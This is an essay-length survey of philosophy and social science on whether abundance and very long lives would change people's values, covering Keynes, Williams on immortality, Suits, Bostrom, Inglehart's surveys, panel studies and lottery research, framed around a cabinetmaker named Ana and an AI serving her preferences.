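In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes set the Great Depression aside and asked how people would live a hundred years later. He predicted that the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high. He reasoned mostly from compound interest. Capital that grows by 2 percent a year multiplies about sevenfold in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1 percent a year. He expected that, barring major wars and a large rise in population, people would solve or nearly solve the struggle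 to get enough to live on, which he called the economic problem.

Keynes didn't expect people to enjoy abundance at first. They had evolved to struggle for subsistence, and he feared a general nervous breakdown like the kind he saw among wealthy wives, who no longer had to cook and mend but had found nothing they liked better. He thought most of the rich had failed badly at leisure. So he suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, since three hours a day would be enough to keep most people contented.

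Keynes also predicted that morals would change. He thought people tolerate greed, and even praise it, because it helps to build up capital, and that they could stop once capital mattered less. They would then regard loving money as a possession as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", and would honour people who know how to enjoy the present. He mocked the "purposive" man, who doesn't love his cat but only its kittens, or rather the kittens' kittens. He might have seen the same attitude in Ana's wish for cabinetmaking to survive after she has lost interest in it.

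Keynes forecast growth well and leisure badly. Output per person in Britain and the United States is now roughly four to six times its 1930 level, despite a world war and a world population about four times as large. But working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his leisure prediction "far off the mark". People also came to think they need more, and those in rich countries now count a washing machine and an internet connection as necessities.

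The moral forecast is harder to judge. Many people still admire large fortunes, but Keynes said we would have to keep pretending greed was good for at least another hundred years. He also said the change depended on relief from need becoming general, which hasn't happened.

Even if Keynes is right, people's terminal values may not have changed. On his account, people praise greed because it is useful, so they could stop praising it without coming to value anything new. Keynes already found the love of money disgusting in 1930. The future people in his essay share his values and no longer have a reason to hide them, so the essay is rather poor evidence of what later generations will value, though it is good evidence of what Keynes valued. The essay also links Jews, without naming them, to a love of compound interest. Many readers today would find that remark more disgusting than avarice, and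 nothing in the essay suggests that he expected this.

### Rivalry after need

Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from needs we feel only if satisfying them lifts us above others. The second kind were the one exception to his optimism, because they rise with the general standard of living and so might never be satisfied. But he thought people would soon satisfy their absolute needs and turn to other things.

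The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth makes this exception more important. As people find it easier to buy ordinary goods, they spend more of their money and effort competing for positional ones, such as a house in an unspoilt place or a senior job. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees any better and everyone is less comfortable. Hirsch thought much of education worked like this, with people studying for longer just to stay competitive for the same jobs.

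Suppose forty houses in Ana's town have a view of the lake. When food and furniture were expensive, most families never thought of trying to get one of them. Now that they have everything else, all three thousand households want the view. The AI could dig a second lake to give more houses a view, but if every household wants the *best* view in town, it can satisfy only one.

Hirsch also thought that growth wears away the honesty and restraint that markets depend on, so he expected wealth to make morals worse, while Keynes had expected it to improve them. Hirsch showed that production can't end rivalry by itself, but how much people care about rank is one of the values that might change. If the older Ana is content with the fourth-best view, for example, she isn't short of anything.

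### Elina Makropulos

People who had plenty and did not age would also have a great deal of time. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed this in a 1973 essay about a character from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir that stopped her ageing at 42, by Williams's count, and she is now 342. She is bored and indifferent to everything. She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

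Williams thought anyone who lived long enough would end up either like Elina or as someone else. He called a desire *conditional* if you have it only because you assume you will go on living. Ana wants oxygen because she expects to be alive, so if she were wondering whether to go on living, wanting oxygen would not help her decide. A *categorical* desire, such as wanting to see her children grow up or to finish a novel, would help because it gives her something to live for. He thought an endless life would be worth wanting only if it were still your life and were suitably related to the aims that make you want to survive now.

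Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct the argument in several steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she now has.
2. After that, she will either be intolerably bored or have new categorical desires.
3. If she is intolerably bored, she has no reason to go on.
4. If all her categorical desires are new, her present self has no reason to want that life.
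5. So she now has no reason to want to live beyond that time.

The fourth step raises the same problem as Ana's love of play. If Williams is right about that step, and Ana changes enough, the forty-year-old cabinetmaker has no more reason to want the player's life than a stranger's. An AI that arranges the world for the player would then do nothing for the cabinetmaker. If he is wrong, the cabinetmaker already has a stake in how the player's life goes, as well as in the workshop.

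Elina is not evidence for any of the steps, because Čapek invented her when he was about thirty-two and could not consult anyone who had lived for three centuries. George Bernard Shaw, who was in his sixties, had no more evidence but came to the opposite conclusion at almost the same time. In his play *Back to Methuselah*, some people live for three hundred years and finally become wise enough to govern.

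### Whether everything gets boring

Fischer (2016), in *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish version of his 1994 paper, replied to the first half of the dilemma. Williams had asked what activity could be so absorbing that nobody would ever tire of it. Fischer saw no reason to require a single activity, since an endless life could mix friendship, music, study and exercise, as ordinary lives do. He also saw no reason to require that such a life never be dull, since we think many mortal lives are well worth living despite long stretches of boredom and even pain.

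Some pleasures do run out. In Fischer's example, someone who is afraid of heights climbs Mount Whitney to prove that he can. He is delighted to reach the top and never wants to climb anything again. But food, sex and music are *repeatable pleasures*, which we can enjoy fully today and want again later if we space them out. Ana may have wanted to pass her apprenticeship only once, but she can look forward to the smell of oak most mornings.

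Other philosophers have suggested projects that can't end. A reader can never finish all the novels, because people keep writing them, and J. J. Wisnewski imagined a musician who masters every instrument and then starts inventing new ones. Shelly Kagan doubts that this helps. He thinks that after billions of paintings, you would still find ones you hadn't seen, but none that were new in a way that could engage you. He may be right about paintings, but the claim is less plausible about friends, since few people would turn down a close friendship because they had already had several.

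Christopher Belshaw suggested that bad memory might protect us from boredom. Whether your twentieth *Hamlet* bores you depends partly on how well you remember the other nineteen. Roy Perrett found the idea of a life of such forgetting nauseating, since someone who forgets her progress can reach the same goal over and over without advancing.

A weakness of Fischer's reply is that a repeatable pleasure may not be enough to live for. In a footnote to *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, Altshuler (2015) observes that someone may begin with a passionate desire for a second date and, after enough dating, just want something to do on a Saturday night. The desire remains, but it has become conditional. Ana could similarly go on enjoying the smell of oak long after it had stopped being a reason to get out of bed. *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022) also questions the claim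 in Fischer's later book on immortality that immortal lives could be recognisably human, arguing that it doesn't fit with the idea that a life gets its meaning as a whole.

Still, Williams's argument requires boredom to be unavoidable, and these replies make that hard to believe. Some people are bored by forty, while others would probably be happy with the same garden for a thousand years. We don't know which kind of person Ana would be after two hundred years.

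### Turning into a stranger slowly

People who escape boredom by changing face the second half of the dilemma. Pereira and Timmerman test it with an example from Jeff McMahan. In his example, you are twenty and will die of an illness within five years. A new treatment would give you about sixty more happy years, but it would change your personality. You would hate the sports you now like, love music you now can't stand, and drop your friends for people who now irritate you.

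They expect most people to hesitate or refuse. If we counted only years, as in one way of weighing the two Anas, the treatment would clearly be the better choice, so the hesitation suggests that people care about staying roughly who they are. But the patient hesitates at twenty, and the example gives us no way to consult him at eighty, when he has had sixty good years and would presumably be glad he took the treatment.

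The treatment also changes people abruptly, while a long life would change them gradually. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads in a rope, which overlap although none runs the whole length. Altshuler lists Fischer and Donald Bruckner among those who give Williams similar replies, and Bruckner has also defended some adaptive preferences. If people's characters change gradually, through ordinary reflection on their circumstances, they are only doing more of what they already do. We will have different interests in old age, but we don't think that is a reason to avoid it.

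David Benatar adds that Williams's argument would also give children no reason to grow up. As a child, either Pereira or Timmerman wanted to be a professional footballer and had no idea what a philosopher did. He would have found his future weird, but he plainly had reason to live to see it. The comparison with Ana is good but imperfect, because a boy half expects to outgrow his ambitions, while Ana at forty thinks, perhaps wrongly, that she has finished growing up.

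Marya Schechtman replies that someone can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. Gradually turning into a political extremist, or into someone obsessed with golf, might even be worse than changing suddenly. She asks that people still recognise themselves in their old values and give them some weight in their decisions, not that they keep living by them. The older Ana would meet this standard if she still gave the workshop some weight when she voted on it, even if she then voted for play.

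Altshuler defends Williams by separating two ways of looking at such changes. Looking forward, Parfit's young nobleman sees a conservative landowner who has abandoned everything he cares about. Knowing that the change will be gradual hardly comforts him, and he might prefer a sudden one that spared him the slow loss. Looking back, the landowner sees a foolish young man, but one who was clearly himself. Peter Goldie, who takes the backward view, points out that we can be ashamed of our past selves in this way only because they were us. He also thinks we need to be free to give up misguided aims.

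People who look backward tend to say that we should wait and see. Altshuler replies that if it is too early to judge an endless life now, it always will be, because there will always be more of it to come. He concludes that the forward view is better suited to Williams's question, though not better in general, and that most of us use both.

He is right about endless life, but Ana is choosing for two centuries, and at two hundred and forty she can look back and say whether she approves. An AI that keeps the workshops open until then is waiting for a definite date. But her approval may come only from the changes themselves, as in Carlsmith's brainwashing example.

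Judging a future life from the present introduces a bias too. On his podcast about the philosophy of death, Matthew Jernberg criticises the demand that a future life be recognisably human. He thinks it means that the future must resemble the present, and calls this an objectionable conservatism about change. If we judge the older Ana by how much she resembles her younger self, we will count what she has learned against her, as well as what she has forgotten.

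### Cabinetmaking as a game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits gave a cheerful account of what people might do all day. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts rules that forbid this because she wants the activity they make possible.

Suits then imagined a Utopia where people can have anything they want without effort and science has answered every question. He argued that playing games would be the only thing left to do. Someone there might still build a house by hand, but it would be a game, like golf, because he could have the house just by wishing for it.

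If Suits is right, we have drawn the line between Ana's two lives in the wrong place. Once a machine can make a table in four minutes, anyone who spends eleven days making one is choosing an unnecessary obstacle, so Ana's cabinetmaking becomes play even if she works exactly as before. The older Ana, who loves play, may spend her mornings at the same bench as the younger Ana, who loved work. She still has the difficulty, the skill and the smell of oak, but she no longer has customers who need a table.

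If an AI makes tables free for everyone, how much a furniture maker loses depends on why she wanted to make them. If she loved the difficulty, the AI can end the trade but leave her a workbench, and her values needn't change. If she loved being useful, working at that bench becomes a kind of play, and she may find it humiliating.

Suits saw this problem. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people in Utopia who can't bear the thought that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than machine-made ones, and that someone needs to solve the old scientific problems again. Eventually they outlaw the computers that made work unnecessary, and building houses and doing science seem vital again. The ending is fiction by a writer fond of games, but it describes one way in which plenty might fail to change people's values. They would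 still want others to need them, and would give up the plenty to be needed again.

### Bostrom's solved world

Keynes imagined a fifteen-hour working week. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, goes further and supposes that we develop superintelligence safely and govern it well, so that human labour becomes obsolete and nobody's effort serves a practical purpose. He calls this condition post-instrumentality. The *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts it with the "shallow" utopias of most earlier writers, in which people still have problems but handle them better.

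Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two kinds of redundancy. With shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs and need a culture that teaches them to enjoy hobbies, nature, art and conversation. With deep redundancy, they also lose the practical reasons for what they do in their free time. Tiny robots can condition their muscles while they sleep, so they don't have to exercise, and an AI can edit new skills into their brains, so they don't have to study. At the bench, Ana could no longer tell herself that she was practising to get better, since she could become as good as she liked overnight.

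*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raised the concern that research would lose much of its value once people could ask a machine that already knew the answers, and questioned who would still care about a Nobel prize. Neil Levy had proposed the pursuit of truth and the quest for justice as projects that would never run out, even for an immortal, but they might run out if an AI completed them. Some readers of the post replied that an AI that served people's wishes would notice if they missed having problems, and could refuse to solve one problem until they had solved another by themselves. The author answered that such problems would still be artificial.

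Many of Ana's present values would survive. She could still enjoy food, friends and music, probably more than she does now. If her daughter wanted a cradle made by her mother, no machine could supply it. Bostrom also proposes *artificial purpose*, in which an AI sets people challenges that stretch their abilities, much as Suits's games do. And he questions the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view that a meaningful life has to produce something good, under which almost no one in a solved world could have one. He asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people would have more opportunity to do there than they have now.

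Ana could reasonably reply that she wanted to make good tables, not just to admire them. Hammerton thinks Bostrom makes a plausible case that life in such a world could be very good, but he notes that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh pleasure against lost purpose, or defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. So we can't tell from the book whether the trade would be worth it. Arena Magazine's reviewer, who read the book on the subway while commuting to a temporary job answering emails, reports Bostrom's remark that almost all of his readers already live in some version of an abundance utopia.

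Bostrom compares his method to a particle accelerator, in which extreme conditions let us study the basic parts of our values. The comparison captures what such cases do well. Ana at forty has never had to say whether she loves her work for its difficulty or its usefulness, and imagining a world where tables are free makes her choose. But the thought experiment shows only the present reaction of a woman who has worked since she was sixteen. If she shudders at the solved world, an AI would be wrong to treat that as a prediction of how the same world would seem to someone who had lived in it for two centuries.

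Bostrom's world also differs from the others in that human nature would become "fully malleable", according to Bookrastinating's description of the book. Bostrom calls this autopotency, which *New Book Summary* defines as the ability to modify ourselves and our own inner states. Williams assumed that people can't decide what bores them. With this technology, Elina could have taken a second elixir that made every song sound new. Bostrom accepts that the feeling of boredom would be easy to abolish. He separately asks whether a person's life has really become boring, so that she ought to be bored even if she isn't.

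Suppose the AI offers Ana two pills when she is forty. One would make her love play for the next two hundred years, and the other would keep her in love with cabinetmaking for just as long. This is a pure case of a self-reinforcing choice, so she would have to make it using her present preferences, including any about how her values should change. She might refuse both pills because she wants to find out how two centuries of plenty would affect her without them. That wish is a meta-preference, and the AI can act on it while she is still forty.

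## Surveys and history: do richer societies hold different values?

Ana can't find out in advance how two centuries of plenty would affect her, but some societies have already moved a little closer to plenty. Western Europeans who grew up after the Second World War had far more food, money and safety than their grandparents. In 1971 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart suggested that this was changing what they cared about, and pollsters have been testing his idea ever since.

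### Inglehart's two hypotheses

In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart (2008) bases his theory on two hypotheses. The first, the scarcity hypothesis, is that people give priority to whatever they need most urgently. Almost everyone would like freedom, but people who are hungry or frightened put food and safety first. Once they have enough of both, they care more about belonging, esteem, and intellectual and aesthetic satisfaction. Inglehart calls the priorities of food and safety *materialist* and the later ones *post-materialist*.

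The socialisation hypothesis is that people form their basic priorities before adulthood, under the conditions they grow up in, and mostly keep them. When a society becomes rich, its values therefore change slowly, as old people die and people who grew up in comfort take their place. Social scientists call this *cohort replacement* (a cohort is everyone born in the same span of years).

The scarcity hypothesis doesn't require anyone's terminal values to change. An apprentice who buys books only once she has bread may have had the same values throughout, as Stigler and Becker would point out. The socialisation hypothesis is stronger. It implies that two people with the same income today will have different priorities because one of them grew up poor, a difference their present circumstances can't explain.

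The second hypothesis also fits poorly with the story of Ana. If she formed her priorities as a girl who would have to earn a living, she should keep most of them after tables become free, and the love of play would appear in her great-grandchildren instead.

### How large the differences are

Interviewers measure these priorities by asking people to choose the most important goals from a list. Materialist goals include economic growth, fighting rising prices and maintaining order. Post-materialist goals include freedom of speech and giving people more say at work and in government. In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than twelve to one among people over 65, while post-materialists were slightly more numerous among people aged 18 to 25.

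A single survey can't show whether this is a difference between generations or an effect of age, because young people might always prefer free speech to stable prices until they get older. So Inglehart followed the same cohorts through surveys up to 2006. If ageing made people materialist, each cohort should have become more materialist. He found no such tendency, and most cohorts ended up slightly more post-materialist than they began. Meanwhile, the three oldest cohorts had mostly died. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one in the six countries, but by 2006 post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

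The differences between countries are even larger. In the surveys Inglehart used, there were 55 materialists for every post-materialist in Pakistan and 28 in Russia, while in Sweden post-materialists outnumbered materialists five to one. The correlation between a country's income per person and its post-materialism score was 0.64, so income statistically accounts for about 40 percent of the variation. Rich countries also have more schooling, different religious histories and usually more democracy, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the difference money caused. Studies of lottery winners and cash grants can better isolate the effect of money, though only on individuals.

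Inglehart thinks people's priorities depend less on their income than on how secure they feel, which also depends on things like the welfare state. The effects of hard times fit this view. When inflation rose, every cohort became more materialist for a while, then went back to roughly where it had been. A longer setback seems to have had a more lasting effect. Europeans born between 1966 and 1985 were no more post-materialist than those born in the twenty years before them, and by 2006 they seemed slightly less so. Their countries had grown richer, but Inglehart points out that most people's real incomes had hardly risen, many young people were unemployed, and governments had cut welfare.

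Keynes expected people to care less about accumulating wealth once they were free from need, and the European surveys give his prediction some support. They also suggest that producing more isn't enough to bring about this change. If Ana's neighbours have free tables but worry that whoever owns the machines might switch them off, they could be as materialist as her grandparents.

Inglehart's figures stop before the 2008 financial crisis, but the World Values Survey, which he founded, completed its seventh wave in 2022. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed the survey's data from 1981 onwards and found that countries' values had moved further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, but neighbouring countries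 also became more alike over time. We therefore couldn't assume that people everywhere would think like Swedes if every region became as rich as Sweden.

### What the questions measure

Someone who chooses "fighting rising prices" during a period of inflation may simply be responding to current prices. In *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, Duch and Taylor (1993) directly challenged the socialisation hypothesis, finding that economic security in people's youth had no significant effect on their scores later in life. The only economic conditions that mattered were those at the time of the interview, and they attributed the higher scores of younger cohorts to education.

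*Economic security and value change* (1994) finds a trend towards post-materialism in all eight West European countries with two decades of data, even after controlling for inflation and unemployment. So economic conditions at the time of each interview don't fully explain the trend. But young people were also spending longer in education during those decades, and these controls can't rule that out as the cause.

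*A Critique of Ronald Inglehart's Theory of Culture Shift* also argues that universities are a powerful cause of post-materialism, and that Inglehart complicates his theory needlessly by treating them as a separate cause. If schooling causes most of the shift, abundance would change people's values mainly by letting more of them study, so it might have little effect on Ana, who at forty has already left school.

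The same critique objects to the idea that politics now divides materialists from post-materialists. Conservatives who argue about abortion care about the same non-material questions as their opponents but give different answers. So even if security frees people to care about how to live, they may still disagree about it.

The list of goals also concerns what a country should do, and someone can put free speech ahead of economic growth without wanting to change how she spends her own time. Inglehart's wider scale, which runs from survival values to self-expression values, is closer to Ana's question because it includes questions about work and leisure. In societies near the survival end, people are more likely to think hard work is one of the most important things to teach a child, and less likely to think leisure and friends are very important. This seems to favour the older Ana, who loves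 play.

However, people near the survival end also tend to put a good income and a safe job ahead of a feeling of accomplishment and working with people they like. Ana at forty loves skilled work for its own sake, so on this question she already answers like someone from a rich society. If the pattern continued under abundance, people might care less about work as a duty or a living and more about work as an accomplishment. Ana's two lives would then be less opposed than they seemed, much as Suits suggested in his account of games. But these correlations are between national averages, so they can't show that any individual who came to value leisure stopped valuing effort.

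### Morris on energy and values

European surveys cover about fifty years, while the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris tried to cover about twenty thousand in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way a society captures energy, including food, fuel and the work of animals, determines how large it can grow and how it has to organise itself, and that its size and organisation favour some values over others.

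Foragers live in small, mobile bands in which nobody can store much or control the rest for long. Morris thinks they therefore mostly reject differences in wealth and rank, but accept a good deal of violence in settling disputes. Farmers need to coordinate much larger populations, protect land and pass it on to their heirs. They regard kings, landlords and the authority of husbands as natural, and tolerate less private violence than foragers do. Societies that burn fossil fuels need educated people who can move between jobs and trade with strangers. Their members object strongly to political and sexual inequality, are more divided about inequality of wealth, and tolerate very little violence.

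Morris thinks this happens through cultural evolution. People try out many ideas about how to live, and groups whose ideas suit their source of energy tend to outgrow, conquer or attract the others. His evidence for foragers comes from archaeology and from anthropologists who lived with recent hunter-gatherers. For farmers, he also has several thousand years of writing and modern studies of peasants. He opens with a memory from a 1982 dig in Greece, when he met a farmer riding a donkey while the farmer's wife walked with a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, the farmer said she didn't have a donkey.

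If Morris is right, Inglehart's trend shouldn't be extended in a straight line, because greater wealth doesn't push values in one constant direction. Farming societies captured more energy per person than foragers did but valued equality less. Fossil fuels raised energy use much further, and values moved back towards equality. In his account, values depend on what a society needs from its members, and a society whose machines do everything might need very little from them. Competition between groups would then no longer favour some human values over others, at least not by rewarding useful workers, and his theory would be little help in predicting what people would come to value.

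Four people reply to Morris in the same book. The historian Jonathan Spence doubts that such broad measurements capture what life in these societies was like, a fair worry given that Morris's scheme puts Athens and medieval China in one category. The classicist Richard Seaford thinks Morris's belief that each age gets the thought it needs is itself an ideology of our own age. His criticism points to a real difficulty with the evidence, because people who gained from hierarchy left most of the written records of farming societies, and we know less about what their servants thought.

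The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values a society happens to hold from the values people ought to hold. She also argues that values can guide people only if they believe those values are really valuable, and not just useful for running a farm or a factory. By her distinction, even if we discovered that abundance reliably produces a love of play, we would not know whether the AI should encourage it. The novelist Margaret Atwood asks what would happen to our values if the energy ran out. No survey covers the collapse of a civilisation, though the cohorts Inglehart studied returned to their old priorities after short recessions.

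### Whether people change or new people replace them

Inglehart compared different samples of people from the same cohorts. To see whether individuals change, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly, which is called a panel study. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses panels from the US General Social Survey, in which each person answered the same questions three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

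Suppose someone says in the first interview that a good mother can have a job, and in the second that she can't. He may have changed his mind, or he may have misread the question or been in a bad mood. The third interview helps to separate these cases. If he changed his mind, his second answer should predict his third better than his first answer does. If he was only wavering around a settled opinion, his first two answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey estimated

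expected third answer = *α* + *φβ* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*)*β* × (first answer).

Here *β* measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and *φ* is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer. If *φ* is 0.5, there is no sign of lasting change. The closer *φ* is to 1, the more the changes between the first two interviews tended to last.

Most of the 183 items scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 showed no evidence of lasting change. One question was whether a woman who has been raped should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all 257 had been wavering, about 129 would have repeated the new answer the third time, but 147 did. That is evidence of about 18 lasting changes, or less than one percent of the sample.

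Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested the same items with another method, most of them in three separate panels. A model of settled opinions fitted better in 71 percent of the 536 resulting cases, and a model of lasting change in 16 percent. Only three items, all things people do or own, showed lasting change in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun in the house.

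The 2020 method doesn't count a shift as change if everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because the shift goes into *α*. Material abundance might well affect people this way. The 2021 method checks for such shifts, and a model with no lasting change of either kind still fitted more than half of the cases well. But each panel lasted only four years, and nothing that happened to Americans during them, even the Great Recession, was nearly as large as the end of work would be.

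Over longer periods, more people change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, found lasting changes within individuals as they grew older, though these were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that Lersch used panels from five countries, lasting 3 to 36 years, and that 297 of his 428 questions showed some lasting change. On average, people moved about 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in ten years.

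Edelmann and colleagues thought the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, since nearly all adults change a little and the useful question is how much. They separated the lasting differences in people's answers into those that existed when a panel began and those that arose during it. Across 609 items, changes during the panel accounted for less than 10 percent of these differences on average. The figure was close to zero for abortion, civil liberties and trust in other people, but much higher for some questions about life satisfaction and government benefits.

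Cohort replacement can't explain every change either. According to Inglehart, the share of people in five West European countries who said homosexuality was never justifiable fell from 44 percent in 1981 to 21 percent in 2006. In 1981, 34 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds and 75 percent of people over 65 had said so. If nobody had changed their mind, the figure could have fallen to 21 percent only if almost no one who came of age after 1981 held this view, so many of the older people must have changed. Kiley and Vaisey likewise found lasting change on all six of their questions about gay rights, which people were arguing about intensely in public at the time.

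Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied values instead of political opinions. They used eleven years of data on 10,860 people between 25 and 70 and found few differences between cohorts. This does little to contradict Inglehart, because most of these people grew up after the war in a secure country, and he had already found that the post-war cohorts were becoming alike. It does suggest that values stop changing with each generation once a society's children all grow up in similar comfort.

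### What very long lives would do

If values change mostly through cohort replacement, abundance would speed up the change by giving each new generation a very different childhood from Ana's. Long life would slow it by keeping Ana's generation alive.

We can estimate the effect with some simple assumptions. Suppose adult life in Ana's town lasts sixty years, adults' ages are spread evenly across those years, and one young person comes of age for each adult who dies. Sixty years after abundance begins, everyone who was an adult at the start will have died. If adult life lasts six hundred years instead, with ages again spread evenly, only a tenth of the adults will have been replaced after sixty years, and only a third after two hundred.

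The birth rate matters as much as the death rate. If nobody dies but young people keep coming of age at the original rate, the newcomers equal the older generation in number after sixty years and outnumber it by more than three to one after two hundred. When the town votes on the workshops, Ana could be in a small minority without having changed her mind. But if people who live for centuries have very few children, her generation could keep its majority almost indefinitely.

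The choice between present and later preferences would then be partly a choice between different people. If an AI waited two hundred years for people to make up their minds, people born in the meantime would also have a say. If it fixed the preferences of everyone alive when abundance began, it would impose them on later people who never agreed to them. Ana's claim to bind her older self is doubtful, and she has even less claim to bind her neighbour's great-granddaughter.

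But Ana might still change, because even an average of 0.07 standard deviations per decade could add up over her twenty decades. If she kept moving in the same direction at that rate, she would move 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the top twelfth. If each decade's change were equally likely to go either way, she would typically end up close to where she started, about 0.3 standard deviations away (0.07 × √20). Nobody has panel data long enough to tell which is more realistic.

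Edelmann and colleagues suggest that adults may change so little because events that could change them are rare, or because people become less able or willing to change as they age. If adults stay the same because their jobs, friends and worries do, losing every customer could change Ana a great deal. If they stay the same because they become less flexible with age, she might keep a cabinetmaker's outlook for centuries, unless the medicine that keeps her body young also restores her flexibility. Kiley and Vaisey found signs that young people are more flexible on some questions. On whether most people can be trusted, for example, all the evidence of lasting change came from people aged 30 or under.

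The longest documented human life, Jeanne Calment's, lasted 122 years. Any claim about what a person would value at 240 therefore extrapolates to about twice the age anyone has reached, under conditions no society has come close to.

### The end of history illusion

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) suggests that if an AI asked Ana at forty how much she expected to change, she would underestimate it. The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them women recruited through the website of a popular television show. Some described how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the same decade of life.

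At every age, people predicted less change in themselves over the next decade than people ten years older remembered over the past one. This was true of personality, of ten basic values such as security and pleasure, and of preferences such as favourite food and music. For values, the gap narrowed with age but persisted among people over 50. In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others said they would pay $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier perform the following week.

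Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories instead of measuring actual change, so people might have exaggerated how much they had changed and predicted the future quite well. The researchers had anticipated this and compared their results with a separate survey that measured 3,808 Americans' personalities twice, about ten years apart. Their coefficient, which equals 1 when two sets of ratings agree perfectly, was 0.52 for measured change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but predict too little future change.

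This comparison is weaker than it looks. People who fill in a questionnaire twice will give slightly different answers even if they haven't changed, which inflates the measured change. People who described their past and present selves did so in one sitting, so their answers were less likely to vary by chance. If real change was smaller than the survey suggested, they remembered more change than had happened, and the predictions were less mistaken than they seemed. There is some reason to suspect this, since most of the changes measured between interviews in the panel studies didn't last.

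Predicting no change can also be sensible. If Ana thinks she may become either more or less hard-working, but can't tell which, her present self may be her best single guess. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to get around this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change as a person, and found the same gap. They also asked about facts that are easy to remember, such as whether people had the same best friend ten years ago. These checks make it unlikely that the method alone produces the illusion, although the question about friends doesn't measure values.

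Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used a survey that followed 2,390 Americans for about eighteen years. They compared how satisfied people expected to be with how satisfied they later were. About 38 percent predicted the amount of change correctly, 26 percent expected too much and 36 percent expected too little. Harris and Busseri correctly concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change, but more people expected too little change than too much.

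In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed data from the same survey and concluded that people did underestimate change. Average satisfaction had stayed level because some people's rose while others' fell. Their analysis better tests whether individuals foresee their own changes, although it too compares a prediction made in one sitting with ratings given years apart. Satisfaction is also not a value, since Ana could become happier at the bench without caring about anything new.

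If Ana says she is certain to love the workshop in ten years, the AI has some reason to be less certain than she is, because people tend to underestimate how much they will change (the end-of-history illusion). But the illusion doesn't show in which direction they will change, and the AI has no evidence about how wrong people's predictions are over two hundred years. The AI could warn Ana that she will probably change more than she expects, but it couldn't honestly tell her that she will come to prefer play.

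## Lottery wins and cash trials: does money change what a person values?

Ana might learn something from cabinetmakers who are already rich. But rich people also tend to have more education and richer parents than poor people do, and some are rich because they always cared more about money. If rich cabinetmakers valued leisure more than poor ones, we couldn't tell whether wealth had changed them. To find out, we would need somebody to hand out large sums at random, which is roughly what a lottery does.

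Suppose two Swedish women, both born in 1957, each hold two tickets in the same monthly draw, and one wins a million kronor, about $145,000. Nothing about them beforehand could have predicted which would win, so across many such pairs, the winners as a group should differ from the others years later only because of the money. The number of tickets has to match because keen gamblers win more often and may already have had unusual tastes. In a randomised cash trial, researchers run the draw themselves and don't have to rely on gamblers.

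### Four things that money might change

Money could change how satisfied Ana is with her life, what she does all day, which policies she supports, or what she values for its own sake. After a large win she might take Fridays off, feel better about her life and want lower inheritance taxes, but love cabinetmaking as much as before. She could also stop loving it and keep going to the workshop out of habit. So a finding that winners are no happier is very little evidence about whether their values have changed. Most studies measure satisfaction, behaviour or political attitudes, but which preferences an AI should serve depends mainly on what people value for its own sake.

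The most famous lottery study, published in 1978 by the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues, compared the satisfaction of 22 lottery winners with that of 22 other people. The winners weren't significantly happier, and they took less pleasure in ordinary things such as eating breakfast. But they could still have been a good deal happier, because with only 22 people in each group the margin of error is about 0.6 standard deviations either way. This weakens the study as evidence that we get used to everything, which is how people often cite it.

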